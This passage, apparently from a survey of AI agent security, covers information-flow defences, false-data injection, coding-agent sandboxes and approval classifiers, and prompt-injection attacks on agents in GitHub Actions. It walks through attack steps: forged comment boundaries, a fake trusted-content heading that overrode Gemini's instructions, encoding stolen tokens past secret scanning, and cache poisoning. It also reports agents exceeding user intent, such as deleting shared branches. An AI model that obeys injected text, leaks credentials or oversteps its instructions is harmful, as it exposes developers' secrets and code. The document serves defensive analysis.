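Labels become more restrictive every time data are combined. Suppose the bug-sorting agent keeps everything it reads in one conversation and follows the two policies above:

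| Event | Label of the new text | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer asks the agent to sort reports | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| The agent reads a private release plan | Trusted, maintainers only | Trusted, maintainers only |
| The agent reads report 412 from a stranger | Untrusted, everyone | Untrusted, maintainers only |
| The agent reads report 413 from a maintainer | Trusted, everyone | Untrusted, maintainers only |

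After reading report 412, the agent can no longer attach a label, because its decisions are untrusted. It also cannot post a public reply, because its answers might reveal the release plan. Report 413 is trusted and public, but the agent cannot act on it either. One ordinary report from a stranger, with no planted instruction, was enough to stop the work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion".

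FIDES delays the problem by putting data in a variable whenever the data's label would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The release plan and report 412 would both go into variables, and the conversation would remain trusted and public. A quarantined model can answer questions about a variable, as in CaMeL. FIDES also lets the main model open a variable and change its plan based on the contents, which CaMeL does not allow, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

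In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection when it had suitable policies. With those policies in force, it completed on average 8 percent more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. When the researchers turned the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text in variables was not enough without rules about its use.

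Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES in 2026. In FIDES, the model isn't shown the policies, so it may open a variable too early and then be unable to finish the task. PRUDENTIA gives the model each tool's policy and the current label of its conversation. Before opening a variable, the model must list the tool calls it still plans to make.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text rather than approve each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email, and the agent then carries out all ten items without further approval. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed, without human help, up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

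These tests included no attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run. A real user might endorse an email without noticing a planted eleventh item, and PRUDENTIA would then carry that out too. People are more likely to read each request when they are asked less often, but each mistake then does more harm.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure the effect of information-flow control on task completion. Earlier tests found losses of up to 30 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, but they compared an agent that may never break a policy with an undefended agent that may make any call. Many real products ask a person before a consequential action, so the undefended agent would have needed many approvals to work safely. The objection is fair for coding agents whose users are at the keyboard. It doesn't apply to a bug-sorting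 agent that runs overnight, because nobody is there to approve its calls.

Other researchers hope to make the labels more precise. One existing method identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes measuring how much information an answer carries about each input, or removing an input to see whether the agent's action changes. Such measurements would remove unnecessary restrictions from many answers. But they would also replace a fixed rule with an estimate, and an attacker might learn to write text whose influence the estimate misses.

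### Writing the policy

All these guarantees depend on a policy, so an agent can still leak data if the policy permits it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a good translation from ordinary language as a formal policy that permits exactly the actions the written intention permits, in every state the system can reach. No program can check this with certainty, because the intention is ambiguous.

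Suppose the maintainers tell the agent to help reporters but not to reveal anything sensitive. A rule against quoting server logs would prevent leaks but also block the line that explains a reporter's problem. If the rule allowed error messages, the agent might post one that contains a customer's name. The maintainers may not know which rule they want until they see such a case.

Existing tools often ask a language model to translate the intention into a policy but do not validate the result. According to the paper, researchers would first have to define words such as "sensitive" for each system, develop restricted forms of language that make checks reliable, and limit how far the policy can depart from the intention.

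Choi and colleagues tested Progent, a system that uses policies to restrict an agent's tool calls and their arguments. The agent still completed 81.4 percent of its tasks, only about five percentage points less than without a defence. But 22.2 percent of the false-data attacks succeeded, because the policies did not restrict the arguments that the attackers had changed.

### False data without instructions

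Most defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from following planted instructions. Choi and colleagues describe attacks that leave the user's instructions in place but falsify the facts the agent acts on. They call this agent data injection and class it as a kind of indirect prompt injection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists malicious data separately, which better fits the definition of prompt injection as planted instructions.

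In one attack, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. The agent's tool returns each comment with its author and their role. An attacker posts a comment containing text formatted to look like a second comment, in which a maintainer recommends a harmful command. The model reads one comment as two and runs the command because the user asked it to apply the maintainer's fix.

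The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three asked for approval before running the command, but the agent's explanation attributed the command to the maintainer, so the user had little reason to object. The researchers used the same approach to make coding agents merge malicious code, by planting a fake code review record in the description of the proposed change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

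An ordinary program would not confuse the two comments. When a comment contains a quotation mark, the tool labels that character as part of the text, and a program reading the data follows the label exactly. A language model only estimates where one comment ends and the next begins. In tests on six models, between 31.3 and 43.3 percent of such attacks succeeded on data in JSON, a common format for tool results. Some still worked when the attacker used the wrong punctuation, such as dollar signs instead of quotation marks.

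On the modified AgentDojo, the results for the 108 false-data attacks were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, an input detector | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews actions | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT, a fixed plan | 40.7 |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7 |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1 |
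| Progent | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0 |

The input detector flagged none of the attacks because they contained nothing that looked like an injected instruction. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the actions matched it. A fixed plan helped only slightly because the attacker didn't need to change it. The last few defences before strict mode performed similarly, with Progent letting through 24 attacks and CaMeL without policies 27.

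Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's normal mode performed worse than it should have because it lost the labels on values that the quarantined model extracted from tool results, which let untrusted data pass the policy check. They attributed this to an implementation bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode stopped every attack because its policy relies on a value's recorded origin, which doesn't change with the name a stranger writes in a comment.

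Random codes disrupt the agent's work much less. The tool adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field, and the model treats only fields with the right code as genuine. The agent still completed 83.3 percent of its tasks. The codes work well when an attacker has to forge a particular field, such as an author's name, but not when the agent only has to count a false entry. For example, an agent that adds up a list of payments may include an invented one even if its code is wrong.

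Developers can also have the harness do some checks instead of the model. In the GitHub attack, the tool returns the correct author field, but the model misreads it. A harness that discarded all comments from non-maintainers would keep the forged comment out of the model's context. This works because the harness can verify who wrote a comment, but the same approach does not extend to most of what a bug report says, since a label that identifies the reporter does not show whether the report is true.

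## How well do sandboxes and approval prompts protect users of coding agents?

The coding agents that most developers use rely on simpler controls than the labels in CaMeL and FIDES. Suppose one of the maintainers downloads an unfamiliar library and asks a coding agent on their laptop to check whether it is safe to use. Up to five controls limit what a hostile file in the library can do:

- Workspace trust is a question about the whole folder, which the user answers before the agent gets its normal permissions there.
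- Permission lists name commands that may run without a question (an allow list) or may never run (a deny list).
- User approval shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer.
- Automatic approval leaves that answer to a classifier, usually a second language model.
- A sandbox restricts what a command can reach while it runs.

Only the sandbox still restricts a command after the user or the harness has allowed it to run.

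### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 the operating system by default let Codex's shell commands write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and blocked their network access. Codex asked the user before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needed the network.

Claude Code relies more on a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, from version 2.1.283. In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

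1. The harness applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
2. The harness lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

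| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews riskier actions | A classifier | The user |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Optional | On |
| Network access for commands | Subject to the classifier, and off by default in the sandbox | Off |
| Files outside the project | Asks before the first read with its file tools | Asks before edits |

Both products therefore run many commands without asking the user. Codex does so because its sandbox limits what a command can access, and Claude Code does so because a model has judged the command acceptable. A user can combine the two protections by turning on Claude Code's sandbox or by letting Codex's classifier, auto-review, answer approval requests.

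Cursor's Auto-review mode uses an allow list, a sandbox and a classifier, in that order. Cursor says that if a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox if the classifier allows it. In its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor warns that the classifier is "not a security boundary".

A deny rule enforces a firm limit more reliably than an instruction in the conversation, because it applies in every mode. If a user tells Claude Code not to push changes to a shared repository, the classifier will block a push. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation.

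### Commands that do more than they show

A permission list usually approves a command based on its opening words, but the rest of the command may be harmful. In the ping attack on Claude Code, for example, the stolen key was in the machine name that followed an allowed command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the flaw to the agent's freedom to run shell commands at any time with any arguments. Developers could allow ping only for particular machines, but they would need a similar rule for every other command that can send data.

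A sandbox without network access should contain a mistake like this, because the look-up could not leave the machine. But Cursor lets commands on the allow list skip its sandbox, so one bad entry removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox.

Users also write very broad allow rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start any other program. Auto mode ignores such rules so that these commands still reach the classifier.

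A check can also examine one file while the action changes another. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by ahacker1, describes such a flaw, which the security company Hacktron found in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Copilot was supposed to require the user's approval before changing sensitive files such as git's configuration. When the agent proposed edits, the harness checked the files to be updated or added, but not the destinations of files to be moved.

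An injected prompt could therefore make the agent edit a harmless file and then move it over git's configuration file. Git would later run a command from that configuration, which could send the user's repository token to the attacker. The prompt could come from a GitHub issue that the user opened in agent mode. This version of the attack depended on which model Copilot chose, so it worked only on users without a paid Copilot licence.

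ahacker1 does not name a fixed version, but the cause points to the remedy, which is to check every path that an edit will write to. The GhostApproval flaws, which involve symbolic links (files that point to other files), raise a similar problem. OpenAI guards git's configuration in another way, by making the project's git folder read-only in Codex's sandbox. The operating system can then refuse the write itself when a sandboxed command attempts it.

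A user or agent can understand a command correctly and still not know what it will download. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's network of security researchers. The demonstration used a repository with ordinary setup instructions and no malicious code. Its Python package failed on first use and displayed an instruction to run a setup command. The agent took this for a normal error and ran the command, which fetched the attacker's text from a DNS record and executed it. This gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

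0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, and that developers treat setup scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code. Showing what will execute would help with scripts already on the machine, but less with downloads, because a server can return something harmless when the agent checks and something malicious when the command runs. Blocking the network would stop the attack, but it would also stop most legitimate setup commands, which have to download packages.

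### The AI Now Institute demonstration

On 8 July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published an attack on the task in the maintainer's example, a security check of an outside library. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* covers these products and models:

| Product | Versions | Models | Approval setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
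| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

The attack needs one of these automatic settings. Both were optional at the time, as The Hacker News (2026) notes.

The researchers added files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. The files presented a hostile program as a normal part of the project's security checks. When the researchers asked the agent for security testing, it inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking for approval. Workspace trust did not help, because the hostile text was in ordinary documentation and the attack changed no settings that would trigger a trust prompt.

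Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. In a separate case, Claude Code had stopped a cruder attack in which a library's maintainer planted an instruction to delete code.

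The classifier's design probably explains part of the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, says that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Text in a hostile file therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. But if the user has asked for security testing and the agent proposes to run the project's security script, the command looks like part of the task.

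The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to gain further privileges or escape a sandbox. The Hacker News reports that the program ran directly on the host machine, without a sandbox. That is hard to reconcile with Codex's documented defaults, and AI Now Institute does not explain what Codex's sandbox did or what the program could access.

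AI Now contacted Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither its report nor the coverage in The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* mentions a reply from either company. There was no patch to install. A month later, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so many users now start with the setting the attack depends on. Later versions of the classifier, which the July tests did not cover, may block the attack.

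Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that no agent should read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. They do not think better models or sandboxes will solve the problem, and they cite two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-25725. In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed that a model update cannot fix the weakness. But he thinks the danger comes from combining untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier as protection.

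Mahammadli's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. The demonstration shows that automatic approval can fail, but it did not test a careful separation of those powers. The maintainer could run the agent on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access. Sandbox flaws are a good reason to add such a layer outside the agent's own sandbox, and needing a second flaw still makes an attacker's job harder.

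### Do people read approval prompts?

A user could have rejected the hostile program if the agent had asked. However, Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, after reporting 93 percent in March. Most of the commands are probably safe, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve 97 percent of them, and the figures do not prove that people are careless.

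Anthropic also tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it.

Testers did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, according to Anthropic. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since more than four in five testers missed the command even near the start.

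Developers working on their own projects might read prompts more carefully than the testers did, because they have more to lose, or less carefully, because they see the same prompts every day. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier. An independent study of developers at work would provide better evidence, but the measured catch rate is so low that the true rate could be much higher without making approval a strong defence.

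The experiment also made human review easier by showing the danger in the prompt. In other cases the prompt hides the danger, so even users who read it carefully cannot know to reject the action. In the 0DIN attack, the user would see an ordinary setup command. In the Hacktron flaw, the harness checked the wrong file, and in Choi and colleagues' attack, the agent attributed the attacker's command to a maintainer.

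People may do better with fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users must reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the higher rate suggests that they read them. But a plan written before the agent opens the library cannot mention the command that the agent later finds there.

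Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them, and that 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell command. For these users, the realistic alternative to automatic approval may be no review at all.

### Automatic approval compared with human approval

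In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

Real mistakes are harder to catch. For its March post, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be roughly 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

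Anthropic's classifier runs each action through a fast filter, then uses a slower check with written reasoning to reconsider whatever the filter flags. Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter by using the filter alone, which misses 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases, compared with 17 percent for the two stages together. But the filter alone would block about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, compared with about four for both stages, and that many interruptions would probably drive users back to the mode without any checks.

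Two other tests in Anthropic's August post covered deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen, into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository is public.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded with Codex's auto-review and 19.03 percent succeeded with full access and no review.

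Those results are weaker evidence about Claude Code's classifier than they seem, because Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09 percent with all permission checks bypassed, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also prepared its attacks against the earlier Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer models. Sonnet 5 resisted all of these attacks on Claude Code 2.1.205 in July, but that same month AI Now got Sonnet 5 to run a hostile program on version 2.1.199. The small difference in version might explain the different outcomes, but the choice of attack is a more likely explanation.

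Automatic approval is therefore a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise click through the prompts or turn them off. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that automatic approval was arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox limits what a command can do, whether or not anyone has judged the command safe. If the AI Now program had run in a working sandbox with no network access, it could not have sent the maintainer's keys to an outside server, even though the model and the classifier had both accepted it. Such a sandbox also blocks legitimate commands that need network access, like installing a package or testing against a remote database. Anthropic calls its own sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure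 each new capability.

When a command cannot finish inside the sandbox, the user or a classifier must again judge whether to allow it. Codex asks the user, and Cursor may use its classifier. An attacker can write a setup script that needs network access, so that the request to leave the sandbox looks reasonable. A user who has just approved several package downloads has little reason to examine the next one.

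Organisations can avoid some of these questions by deciding in advance which destinations an agent can reach. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a network policy that allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Data can still leave through an approved site if strangers can read what the agent posts there. Codex also checks that an approved domain name does not lead to a private network address, but an attacker who controls the domain can change the address after the check. OpenAI acknowledges that its protection reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

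Another solution is to give commands network access only at the start. Codex's cloud version installs a project's dependencies in a setup phase that has network access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent begins work. If the agent later reads an injected instruction, the attacker has much less to steal. A hostile installation script would still run during setup, while the secrets are present.

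A sandbox does not protect files that it lets commands access. By default, Cursor's sandbox lets commands read the whole filesystem, which can include keys stored outside the project. OpenAI lets Codex users make chosen files unreadable, such as those containing local secrets. Without such a rule, a command can print a key into the agent's context even if it cannot send the key anywhere. The agent might then pass the key to an MCP tool, which runs outside Codex's sandbox.

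Containers have the same limitation, since they isolate a program from the rest of the machine but don't protect what the user puts inside with it. Codex's sandbox may not work inside a container. In that case OpenAI suggests relying on the container's isolation, but it warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

A sandboxed agent also needs to change the project's code. An injected instruction can make it add a backdoor without breaking the sandbox's rules about files or networks. The backdoor does nothing harmful in the sandbox, but it gains the developer's full permissions when the developer runs the program outside it, or a customer's permissions when the customer installs the next release. OpenAI advises users to run tests and review Codex's changes as they would any other proposed change.

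## What can go wrong when agents run in automated build pipelines?

An agent in a CI/CD pipeline starts automatically when something happens in the repository, so nobody is there to read an approval prompt. The machine it runs on may also hold the project's credentials. If the maintainers move their bug-sorting agent from a laptop into a pipeline, any stranger who files a bug report can start it.

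### How an agent job runs

GitHub Actions is GitHub's CI/CD service. Maintainers describe each automated task in a workflow file, which they keep in the repository. For the bug-sorting agent, a run would go like this:

1. Someone files a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue. GitHub starts every workflow whose file lists new issues as a trigger.
2. GitHub assigns the job to a runner, the machine that carries out its steps. Each step is either a command or an action, a ready-made component that other projects can reuse.
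3. The job receives a repository token, and the workflow file can limit what that token may do. The job may also receive stored secrets, such as the key that pays for the model or a credential for publishing releases.
4. One step starts the agent, often through an action such as Anthropic's claude-code-action or OpenAI's codex-action. The prompt combines the maintainers' instructions with details of the event, which may include the issue's title and text.
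5. The agent uses its tools on the runner, and later steps may use its answer.

An attacker can exploit either the agent's tools or its answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository that had both weaknesses. One job pasted the title and text of each new issue into Codex's prompt and asked for suitable labels. A second job passed the answer to a shell script, which applied the labels. An attacker could write an issue to try to make Codex misuse its tools in the first job, or return an answer that made the script do something unwanted in the second. OpenAI acknowledged the report. Wang and colleagues recommend restricting who can start such a job and checking the model's answer against a fixed list before a script uses it.

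An agent outside the pipeline can also gain power by starting a job inside it. Goel points out that even a sandboxed agent may be able to trigger a workflow that holds production credentials. In Goel's small experiment, pipeline scripts leaked secrets, and the undefended agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs.

### Which triggers supply secrets

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository's code. Outsiders usually prepare one in a fork, their own copy of the repository. The ordinary `pull_request` trigger runs the workflow file from the proposed change, so an outsider can rewrite the commands that the job runs. GitHub therefore gives these jobs a read-only token and withholds the repository's secrets.

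That restriction made it hard to automate simple tasks such as labelling or commenting on pull requests, so GitHub introduced another trigger, `pull_request_target` (GitHub, 2021). It runs the workflow file from the project's own code, which the outsider cannot change, and gives the job access to secrets and a token with write permission. Workflows triggered by comments work similarly, because GitHub runs them from the repository's default branch, which holds the main version of its code.

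*Triggers and Privilege*, a security guide, compares the main triggers:

| Trigger | Who can cause it | Repository token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of new code | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
| `pull_request` from the same repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | Read only | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |
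| New issue or comment | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |

Maintainers can give the token fewer permissions, and a workflow file has to name each stored secret it uses. According to RunsOn, an administrator of a private repository can also loosen the rules by choosing to send secrets and tokens with write access to pull requests from forks.

These rules protect against strangers who supply code. A fixed script that labels every new issue can safely run with a powerful token, as long as it never executes the issue's text. An agent reads the same text and may follow instructions in it. A stranger who cannot change the workflow can therefore influence what the job does with its token and secrets by posting a public comment.

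### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. He called it Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Guan first got the attack to work on Claude Code, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test it on the other two agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

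| Agent | Where the text entered | Credentials exposed | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, repository token | Comment on the pull request, or the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Repository token, personal access token, two Copilot credentials | File in a new pull request |

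Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It pasted the title of the pull request directly into its prompt, did not restrict Claude's tools, and let every command inherit the job's environment variables. A malicious title made Claude list the running processes along with their credentials. The action then posted the list as a "security finding". The same text appeared in the job's log, which an attacker could read without leaving anything in the public discussion.

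The researchers attacked Gemini by adding a fake "trusted content section" heading after the prompt's section for additional content, which held text from outsiders. According to ThreatCluster's copy of a news report, this overrode Gemini's safety instructions and made the agent publish its own API key.

Copilot starts work when someone assigns an issue to it, so this attack needed a victim to assign the issue. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which Copilot reads but GitHub doesn't display. A maintainer would see only a harmless request for debugging.

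GitHub had also given Copilot three protections that do not depend on the model, and the attack got past all of them:

- **Environment filtering** removed credentials from the shell in which Copilot runs commands. The agent's main program and its MCP server kept theirs, and a command in the shell could read the environment of those other processes.
- **Secret scanning** searched each commit for text that looked like a GitHub token. The injected instructions had Copilot encode the stolen data first, so the tokens no longer had their recognisable form.
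- **The network firewall** blocked connections to unapproved sites. It had to allow GitHub, because Copilot delivers its work there, and the stolen data left as a file in an ordinary pull request.

GitHub could fix the first protection by running commands where they cannot inspect the agent's other processes. The second and third are harder to fix because a coding agent must be able to send files with almost any content to GitHub. Preventing the shell from reading credentials is therefore more important than detecting them in outgoing data.

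Anthropic rated its flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.4, and paid a bounty of $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan used Copilot's own code to show that the filter existed to prevent this kind of theft, then paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation. None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register.

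The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked the command that lists processes and added to its documentation that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that both agents kept the same broad tools, so in principle the attack should still work on Claude with different text. Other commands can reveal the same information as the blocked one, but he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

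Guan gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they work. The attack on Claude arrives in a pull request, and GitHub withholds secrets from a stranger's pull request by default. The attack would therefore work only in a repository whose maintainers had chosen `pull_request_target` or otherwise given such jobs their secrets, a limit that its severity score does not reflect. GitHub has no comparable default protection for issues and comments.

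### A permission check that accepted any bot

By default, Anthropic's general-purpose action, claude-code-action, can change a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files, so only users with write access are supposed to be able to start it (The Hacker News, 2026).

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described a flaw in this restriction. The check let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]", which GitHub adds to the names of GitHub Apps. These are automated accounts that normally get their permissions in a repository when an administrator installs them there. But anyone can register an App, install it on their own repository, and use the resulting token to open an issue in any public repository. The action never checked whether the App had write access to that repository.

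RyotaK explained the consequences using the issue-sorting workflow from Anthropic's Claude Code repository. An issue worded like an error message made Claude read the job's environment variables and write them into the issue, where the attacker could see them. The variables included credentials for requesting an identity token, a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the running workflow and its repository. Anthropic's server exchanges this token for a Claude App token that can change the repository's code, so an attacker with the stolen credentials could obtain the same access.

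The action's own repository ran a similar workflow. An attacker could have altered the action's code there, and the altered version would have reached every repository that used the action.

Anthropic received the report on 12 January 2026 and fixed the check four days later. The action now confirms in both of its modes that a human account started the job, where previously only one mode did. Anthropic rated this and related flaws 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total.

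The related flaws came from a setting that lets people without write access start the action. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky, but its example workflow for sorting issues opened the action to everyone, and many projects copied the example. The job's token could only edit issues, which sounds harmless. RyotaK showed how an attacker could use it to take over the repository:

1. The attacker files an issue that makes Claude include the token in its summary of the job, which anyone can read.
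2. The attacker waits until a trusted user mentions Claude in another issue, which starts a workflow with more powerful credentials.
3. Before Claude reads that issue, the attacker uses the stolen token to insert instructions into it.
4. Claude treats the instructions as the trusted user's and reveals the more powerful credentials.

Anthropic now turns the public summary off by default, ignores text edited after the job starts, and removes credentials from the environment of the commands Claude runs. Version 1.0.94 includes these changes and the corrected permission check. RyotaK reports that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfiguration, and still advises against letting strangers start the action, even with limited permissions.

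Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reports another flaw in the same safeguards in a later version, 1.0.185. That version checked permission for one event but used a different event to decide which comments were too late to include. Anthropic scored the flaw at 7.5. Tying both checks to the same event fixes it.

### Khan's demonstration against Cline

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of the coding agent Cline added a workflow much like the bug-sorting agent. Claude read every new issue and had access to a shell, and the maintainers' settings let anyone with a GitHub account start the workflow.

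In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) describes testing an attack on a copy of the repository. An issue title made Claude install a software package, and a script in the package then ran Khan's code on the runner. The attack worked in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made. Claude had no chance to examine the script because the script ran during installation.

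That first step gave an attacker little, since the job's token had few permissions and the only secret the attacker could reach directly was the Anthropic API key. The release credentials belonged to a separate job that published a new test version of Cline every night. But both jobs shared a cache of downloaded packages, kept so that later jobs don't have to download them again.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save malicious ones under the same names. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with the release credentials. Khan had automated this technique and used it in other disclosures, but the test on the copy of Cline's repository covered only the first step of the attack. Khan inferred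 the rest by reading Cline's workflow files.

### The attack on Cline's release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after Cline had left several messages unanswered. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow. It also stopped its release jobs from using the cache and began to replace its credentials. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) admits that the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry through which it distributes its command-line program. The page the team used to check its work showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

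Someone used that token at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives the same time and change. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors were unaffected.

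According to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Khan was not responsible. How the attacker got the token is less certain than many accounts suggest. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the same flaw. Both grith and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* report that the attacker found Khan's demonstration code before Khan published the flaw.

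Prompt injection was probably the first step in the theft, and Khan supplies some supporting evidence. Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matches traces left by Khan's own cache tool. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working npm credentials for Cline. But Khan calls the issue-sorting job only the most obvious way in, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. None of these accounts traces the theft to a particular issue.

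The usual figure of about 4,000 installations appears in grith's account and in AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection*, but Cline's post-mortem gives no number. If the figure comes from npm's download counts, it would include automated builds and repeat installations, so the number of separate developers is probably lower.
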